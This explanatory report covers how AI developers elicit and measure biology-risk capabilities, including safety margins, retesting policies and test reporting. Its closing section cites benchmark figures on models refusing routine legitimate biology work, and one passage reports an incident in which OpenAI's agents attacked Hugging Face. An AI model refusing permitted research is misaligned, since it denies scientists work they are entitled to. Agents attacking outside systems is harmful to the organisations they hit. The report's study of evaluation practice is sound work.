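Weak elicitation is most plausible as an explanation for the cloning result. About half of those who attempted the task used a plan that couldn't work, the models were sensitive to poor prompts, and tools help most with sequence problems. But even the best model in Zhang and colleagues' study answered about half of the molecular biology questions incorrectly when it received the complete question, so some participants would probably have received bad advice however well they asked.

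Weak elicitation explains less of the result in the other core tasks. In cell culture, people with models already did somewhat better, and 55% of the internet-only group succeeded without one, so better elicitation had less room to help. In virus production, fewer than one in five people in each group succeeded. Participants could attempt that task only after they had kept cells alive, and they had to carry it out by hand. Better advice might have improved their choice of materials, but they would still have needed practice.

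So few participants achieved the main outcome that the trial would not have detected a modest benefit, however good the elicitation was. The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models didn't turn ordinary novices with a few hours' training into competent laboratory workers in eight weeks. It is much weaker evidence about what a practised user with specialist software could have achieved with the same models, because nobody in the trial worked that way.

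### How to tell user failure from model failure

The trial's records could help answer the question without another eight weeks in the laboratory. For each failed step, analysts would need to know what the participant asked, what the model answered, what the participant then did, and whether the same model could have given a better answer. The table shows which cause each finding would suggest.

| Observation | Likely cause of the failure |
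|---|---|
| The participant never asked about the step | User |
| The model was wrong, but answers correctly when given information that the participant left out | User |
| The model is wrong even with complete information, but correct with sequence software | Missing tool |
| The model is wrong with complete information and suitable tools | Model |
| The model was right, but the participant didn't follow its advice | User |
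| The participant followed correct advice and the experiment still failed | Hands-on skill, or a detail missing from the advice |

The most useful test would rerun the participants' questions on the same model versions, first as written and then in an improved form. If the improved questions produced correct answers most of the time, poor prompting would explain much of the bad advice. If the answers stayed wrong until the models had sequence software, the lack of that software would matter more than the prompting.

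Whoever rewrites the questions must not know the answers, or they may include the solution by accident. The rewritten questions should contain only information that a novice in the laboratory could have supplied. Analysts would have to ask each question several times, because a model that answers correctly three times in ten can look capable or incapable in a single attempt. They would also need access to the original model versions, which may become difficult as developers retire them.

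Replaying the conversations can't show whether better advice would have led to more successful experiments. Researchers would need a new trial that compares participants whose model has tools with those whose model doesn't, and adds a group trained for several weeks instead of four hours. If the longer training raised the success rate, user skill had been a limit, but if only the tools raised it, the problem had been the lack of tools. Random assignment would also avoid the difficulty with heavy users, since the researchers would decide who received more training.

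Such a trial would be expensive. The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, according to METR's co-author. With success rates near 6%, each group would need hundreds of people. Researchers could reduce that number by choosing an outcome that about half the participants achieve, such as cell culture or an intermediate step in cloning. Even then, detecting a gain as large as the one measured in cell culture would take about 150 people per group.

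## How do developers and evaluators allow for gains that come after the test?

Developers have to decide whether to release a model before anyone knows how much more capable it will become with better prompts, tools or training. To allow for those gains, they can test with the strongest elicitation available, keep a safety margin below the danger threshold, and test the model again later. They can also publish their test conditions so that outsiders can judge the result. Company policies and the European Union's code of practice combine these methods in different ways.

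### Testing with the strongest available elicitation

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out when a model needs stronger safeguards. Under it, the company tests a helpful-only version of the model at its highest settings, with the best scaffolds available at the time. If OpenAI plans to release the weights, the tests should also include fine-tuning, because users will be able to fine-tune the model themselves. The aim is to match what a capable attacker could get from the model. Even so, OpenAI treats any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling".

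The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI has a similar rule. Developers can follow the code to show that they comply with the AI Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, signatories must use at least state-of-the-art elicitation, and their methods must match the abilities of likely attackers and the way people will use the model. In the code's safety chapter, reproduced in the institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories also agree to consider, as far as they can reasonably foresee, what other software people might connect to the model and how much computing power will be available while it answers. Their assessments should therefore allow for scaffolds and longer reasoning that other people add.

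Developers vary considerably in the elicitation they report. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute compared the elicitation described in several companies' documents. Anthropic reported using tools, agent software, longer reasoning, repeated attempts, helpful-only versions and prompts revised after studying failures in its chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. OpenAI said it had used helpful-only versions, scaffolds and prompting on GPT-5 where relevant, but did not say in which tests. Google DeepMind reported prompt engineering in the same field for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but mentioned scaffolds, tools and repeated attempts only for other subjects, such as cybersecurity. The institute found no mention of elicitation for at least four of the five other developers. Google DeepMind may have done more than it reported, but an outsider has less reason to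 trust a low biology score for Gemini 2.5 Pro than the same score for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

A recent OpenAI release shows how much the choice of version can affect a test score. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that GPT-Rosalind-6, a biology product launched in October 2026 for approved organisations, has the same weights as OpenAI's main model, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI changed only which requests the model answers and who can use it. On a test of knowledge related to biological risk, Astra refused 29.2% of the questions and scored 63.3%, while Rosalind refused 9.4% and scored 78.3%, a gain of 15 points without further training.

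OpenAI then counted Rosalind's remaining refusals as correct answers, which raised the score to 85.0%, past the 80% that OpenAI treats as a sign of High capability on this test. The adjustment is generous, since the model would probably have got some of those questions wrong, but it puts an upper limit on how much the refusals could have lowered the score. It doesn't account for better prompts or tools, which might correct some of the answers that the model did give.

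### How a safety margin works

Even the strongest elicitation covers only methods that exist on the day of the test, so a tester also needs a margin for methods that people develop later. METR noted in 2024 that later gains could come from the developer before its next round of tests, or from reckless or malicious outsiders, particularly if they steal the weights.

Suppose, to take invented figures, that a developer's danger threshold is 60% and its model scores 45%. The developer expects later elicitation to add 10 points, with an error (a standard deviation) of 8 points. The expected later score is 55%, which is still below the threshold. If the gain follows a normal distribution, the chance that the model will cross the threshold anyway is

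chance of crossing = 1 − Φ((60 − 55) / 8) = 1 − Φ(0.625) ≈ 27%

Here Φ is the share of a normal distribution below a given value. A developer that looked only at the expected score would call the model safe and be wrong more than a quarter of the time.

The table shows how the chance of crossing changes with the two assumptions.

| Expected gain (points) | Error of 4 points | Error of 8 points | Error of 16 points |
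|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1% | 11% | 27% |
| 10 | 11% | 27% | 38% |
| 15 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

To reduce the chance to 5% with the original assumptions, the developer would need a margin of 10 + 1.645 × 8, or about 23 points. The developer could then treat the model as below the threshold only if the model scored 37% or less.

This calculation probably makes the margin look safer than it is. The score of 45% has its own error of about 5 points on a 100-question test, and including it raises the 27% chance of crossing to 30%. Gains also may not follow a normal distribution. If most new methods add little but an occasional one adds a lot, as the new scaffold did for GPT-4 Turbo's hacking score, a 23-point margin will fail more often than one time in 20.

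### Why margins are hard to set

Nobody knows the right figures for such a calculation, because testers measured most past gains, including METR's 8 points, on tasks outside biology. Gains within biology vary so much that an average would mean little. Turning on reasoning added 2 to 4 points on BioLP-Bench, while one scaffold added up to 37 points on questions about DNA and protein sequences. A tester who added the smallest of these gains to the invented model's score would expect a later score of 47%, and one who added the largest would expect 82%, so the two would make opposite decisions about the model.

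The first version of Anthropic's safety policy, from 2023, mentioned a sixfold "scaling buffer", a margin expressed in training scale instead of test points. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges in the policy's record of changes that its tests in one field were not designed to establish that buffer. Anthropic could not confidently predict a buffer with its techniques, so it relied on observation and rough predictions.

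Later documents have mostly avoided numbers. A subsequent version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* let the company release a model under its existing safeguards if it was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. METR (2025), in an outline of a safety framework that follows the EU code, asks for "appropriate safety margins". Both phrases leave the developer to judge how large the margin should be, and an outsider cannot check that judgement without knowing what gain the developer expected.

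Poor elicitation may not change a test's conclusion if the model is very far below the threshold. Anthropic admitted that some of its 2024 tests had lacked basic techniques, such as choosing the best of several answers or asking the model to reason step by step, but considered the risk of substantially underestimating its models low. An Anthropic employee was more critical in a discussion of *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, writing that the elicitation had fallen significantly short, but that the models were so far below the thresholds that better elicitation was unlikely to take them across.

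That defence was reasonable in 2024, but it no longer applies to the leading models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models in the family, including the smallest, as High in biology and chemistry. For OpenAI's newest hosted models, the relevant margin is therefore the distance to the company's next threshold, Critical. A model reaches that level if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new kind of threat, or could carry out all the engineering with connected equipment and no human help. Testers have even less evidence for judging this margin, because most measured gains in biology come from written questions with known answers.

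The AI Security Institute suggests that elicitation experiments could be an inexpensive way to improve forecasts of later gains, since what a model can do today with a great deal of help may indicate what models will do more easily later. Developers could measure these gains more directly by keeping the weights of old models and running the same unpublished biology test on them each year with that year's best methods. After several years they would know how much a fixed model gains on the task that concerns them, although gains over the next few years could differ.

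### When to test again

A developer that cannot predict later gains can look for them by repeating its tests. The table compares what different policies require.

| Policy | When the developer assesses its models again |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 1 (2023) | Every three months |
| Anthropic, version 2 (2024) | After six months, or more than a fourfold increase in effective compute |
| Anthropic, version 3 (2026) | In reports on the risk from all its released models, every three to six months |
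| OpenAI (2025) | For each new frontier model, a much more capable agent, a major change in how it offers a model, or an unexpected jump in capability |
| EU code (2025) | Light tests at trigger points that the developer chooses, and a full assessment at least before release |

Anthropic needed a time limit in addition to a measure of effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for improvements in training methods, because fine-tuning and other elicitation can improve a model without a larger training run. It allowed six months for such gains to accumulate. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* objected that Anthropic had promised only to check "routinely" whether a full assessment was due, and called for a firm commitment to one at least every six months. An Anthropic employee disputed this criticism.

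Anthropic lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six after finishing one round three days late. Its staff had used the extra days to improve their elicitation, and the company wanted to avoid rushed work. If a new method is equally likely to appear at any time, the change means it will go untested for an average of three months instead of six weeks. That delay seems justified if the longer interval produces much better tests, since an earlier but careless test might miss the gain altogether.

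Version 3, which took effect in February 2026, replaced this arrangement with regular Risk Reports. In its announcement, excerpted by AI for Less Suffering, Anthropic explained that its fixed capability levels had proved more ambiguous than it expected, and that the science of testing could not give "dispositive answers" about them. The reports cover every model Anthropic has released, so older models stay under review. However, a report will catch later gains only if Anthropic reruns its tests with current methods instead of reusing old scores. Revisions in April and May 2026 allowed the trust that helps govern the company to request outside reviews of the reports, and refined the rules for updates on single models between reports.

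*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, cautiously supports the new approach. It argues that a company does better to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow. It adds that the overall effect depends on how Anthropic carries out the changes and how other developers respond.

Most of OpenAI's triggers for reassessment are its own actions, such as opening a model to fine-tuning, releasing its weights or adding major features. OpenAI seems to apply them to its biology products. It assessed GPT-Rosalind-5.5 after training it further from GPT-5.5, as the *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* describes, and it assessed GPT-Rosalind-6 even though the weights had not changed. A better scaffold published by someone else would not set off any of these triggers. For that case, OpenAI promises to follow developments in elicitation and reassess "as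 needed", without a deadline.

OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would revise its framework. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) attributes the decision to an incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, and to early evidence that Astra might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. The changes it describes concern monitoring, security and alignment (making models behave as their developers intend), so they may do little to improve elicitation in biology.

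The EU code comes closest to covering gains from outside the company. Developers can define trigger points by elapsed time, by the computing power available while a model answers, or by what the model can connect to. They must also monitor a model after release and widen their assessment if they find reason to. But each developer chooses its own trigger points, so the protection depends on whether new methods would set them off. According to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission could begin enforcing the underlying legal duties in August 2026, with powers that include demanding access to a model or ordering its recall.

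### Reporting how the test was done

If developers describe how they elicited the model's capabilities, outsiders can make their own allowance for later gains. For example, SecureBio reported that it had access to two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 for one week in April 2026, with OpenAI's biology filter switched off. Readers can tell from this that the filter did not lower the scores, and that an attacker with several months might find more than SecureBio did.

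Some test conditions change the score enough to mislead. Infobae reports that OpenAI corrected Astra's score on SecureBio's World Class Biology test from 61.6% to 59.2% on the day it released GPT-Rosalind-6. SecureBio had originally tested Astra with web search on and the comparison models with it off. The error was only 2.4 points, but finding it required a record of the settings.

The AI Security Institute has turned such advice into a checklist for its own researchers. They begin with a baseline, to measure what each method adds, and run a small pilot before the main experiment. They check that the test's answers have not leaked into the material used to improve the model. They look for major failures, such as a tool that doesn't work, and try every prompting technique that might help. They record both the methods that worked and those that failed, in a common format. This record would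 also help outsiders, because a low score is more convincing if several methods failed to raise it. The institute says that parts of elicitation remain a craft, and treats its advice on them as provisional.

Testers can also write down their methods and planned analysis before they see any results, which scientists call pre-registration. *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, proposes a protocol for pre-registering AI tests. The protocol would make it harder to try 20 prompts and report only the one that happened to score highest. It would also stop a developer from trying two methods and reporting only the lower score.

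Developers know their models best, so their help can improve an outside test. But they may also have a commercial interest in a low score, so their involvement may make the test less independent. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, OpenAI suggested ways to get the most out of the model while SecureBio kept control of its methods, which seems a sensible compromise. SecureBio also publishes the principles it works by, which build on a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum.

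Testers cannot publish everything, because a prompt that draws out dangerous knowledge would also help an attacker. They can still publish the types of method they used, the hours they spent and how many points each method added to the score. They can share the details privately with a government institute or another trusted reviewer.

### Why hosted models allow more room for error

One of the laboratory trial's co-authors writes in a METR post that a careful trial takes many weeks, while a company may have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. The co-author therefore proposes separate trials about twice a year, each covering several models, to check whether the quicker tests used for each release can be trusted.

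This means some models will be in public use before a trial has tested them. METR's co-author thinks that may be acceptable for a model on the developer's own servers, because the developer can tighten the safeguards if the trial finds more uplift than expected. A few months of higher risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely. The argument fails if the possible harm is too great to accept even for a few months, if the next trial is too far away, or if the developer cannot reverse the release, as with open weights.

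How long a margin has to last depends on how the model is released. For a hosted model that the developer tests every six months, the margin has to cover about six months of gains, plus any made while the developer responds. For an open-weight model, it has to cover all the gains that anyone will ever make with those weights. If elicitation added 4 points a year (an invented rate), a hosted model would gain 2 points between tests, and an open-weight model would gain 20 points in five years. This is a good reason to require a larger margin before releasing weights.

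Tightening the safeguards on a hosted model only partly helps. It can't undo advice that users have already received, and it doesn't protect against somebody who has stolen the weights. It also works only if the developer has safeguards ready. METR's co-author estimates that recent filters for dangerous requests took teams of engineers months to develop, and urges companies to build them before a trial shows they are needed.

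### Does planning for future gains restrict useful biology?

Some of the questions that could help an attacker also come up in vaccine research or the study of infections. If developers assume that every model will gain a great deal after its test, they may block such questions because of a danger that nobody has demonstrated. A developer that added 20 points to every score would treat a model at 45% as though it had crossed a 60% threshold, even if the real gain was only 2 points. It would then relax its safeguards only if a model scored very low.

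Researchers already meet many unnecessary refusals. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* reports that refusal rates across different models and agent software ranged from 7% to 74% on routine biology tasks, and from 1% to 62% on tasks written to imitate threats. The models refused legitimate research more often than the imitation threats. In many cases a separate filter blocked the request, as it did for 40% of GPT-5.5's routine tasks. These results come from a company's blog, and they don't show that safety margins caused the refusals, since a developer might block the same requests because of what its model can already do. But they do show that excessive caution hinders legitimate research, and that current filters often block the wrong requests.

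One reply to this objection is the precautionary principle, which the signatories of the EU code accept for serious risks that scientists cannot yet assess fully. If a developer waits for proof of a large gain, an attacker may be the first to demonstrate it. This is a strong reason to keep some margin, but it doesn't determine how large the margin should be, and alone it would justify almost any restriction. Developers can answer the objection better by basing the margin on gains measured on similar biology tasks, and by reducing it if repeated tests of old models find little improvement.

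A developer could respond to a larger margin by testing more often, monitoring use more closely or keeping the weights private, rather than by making its models refuse more requests from everyone. The signatories of the EU code agree that good methods should reduce biological risk "without unduly reducing beneficial biomedical capabilities", and accept that this precision takes more effort. METR's co-author argues that building safeguards early also helps, because developers can use customer feedback to reduce the number of scientific questions their models wrongly refuse.

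Developers can limit who uses a capability instead of withholding it from everyone, as with GPT-Rosalind-6. On OpenAI's biological-risk test, it refused about a third as many questions as Astra, but only approved organisations can use it. They must show a legitimate purpose in the life sciences and control who has access, and a qualified person must review the model's output before it informs an experiment. A biologist who works alone, or whose institution cannot meet these conditions, is left with Astra, which refuses more questions.
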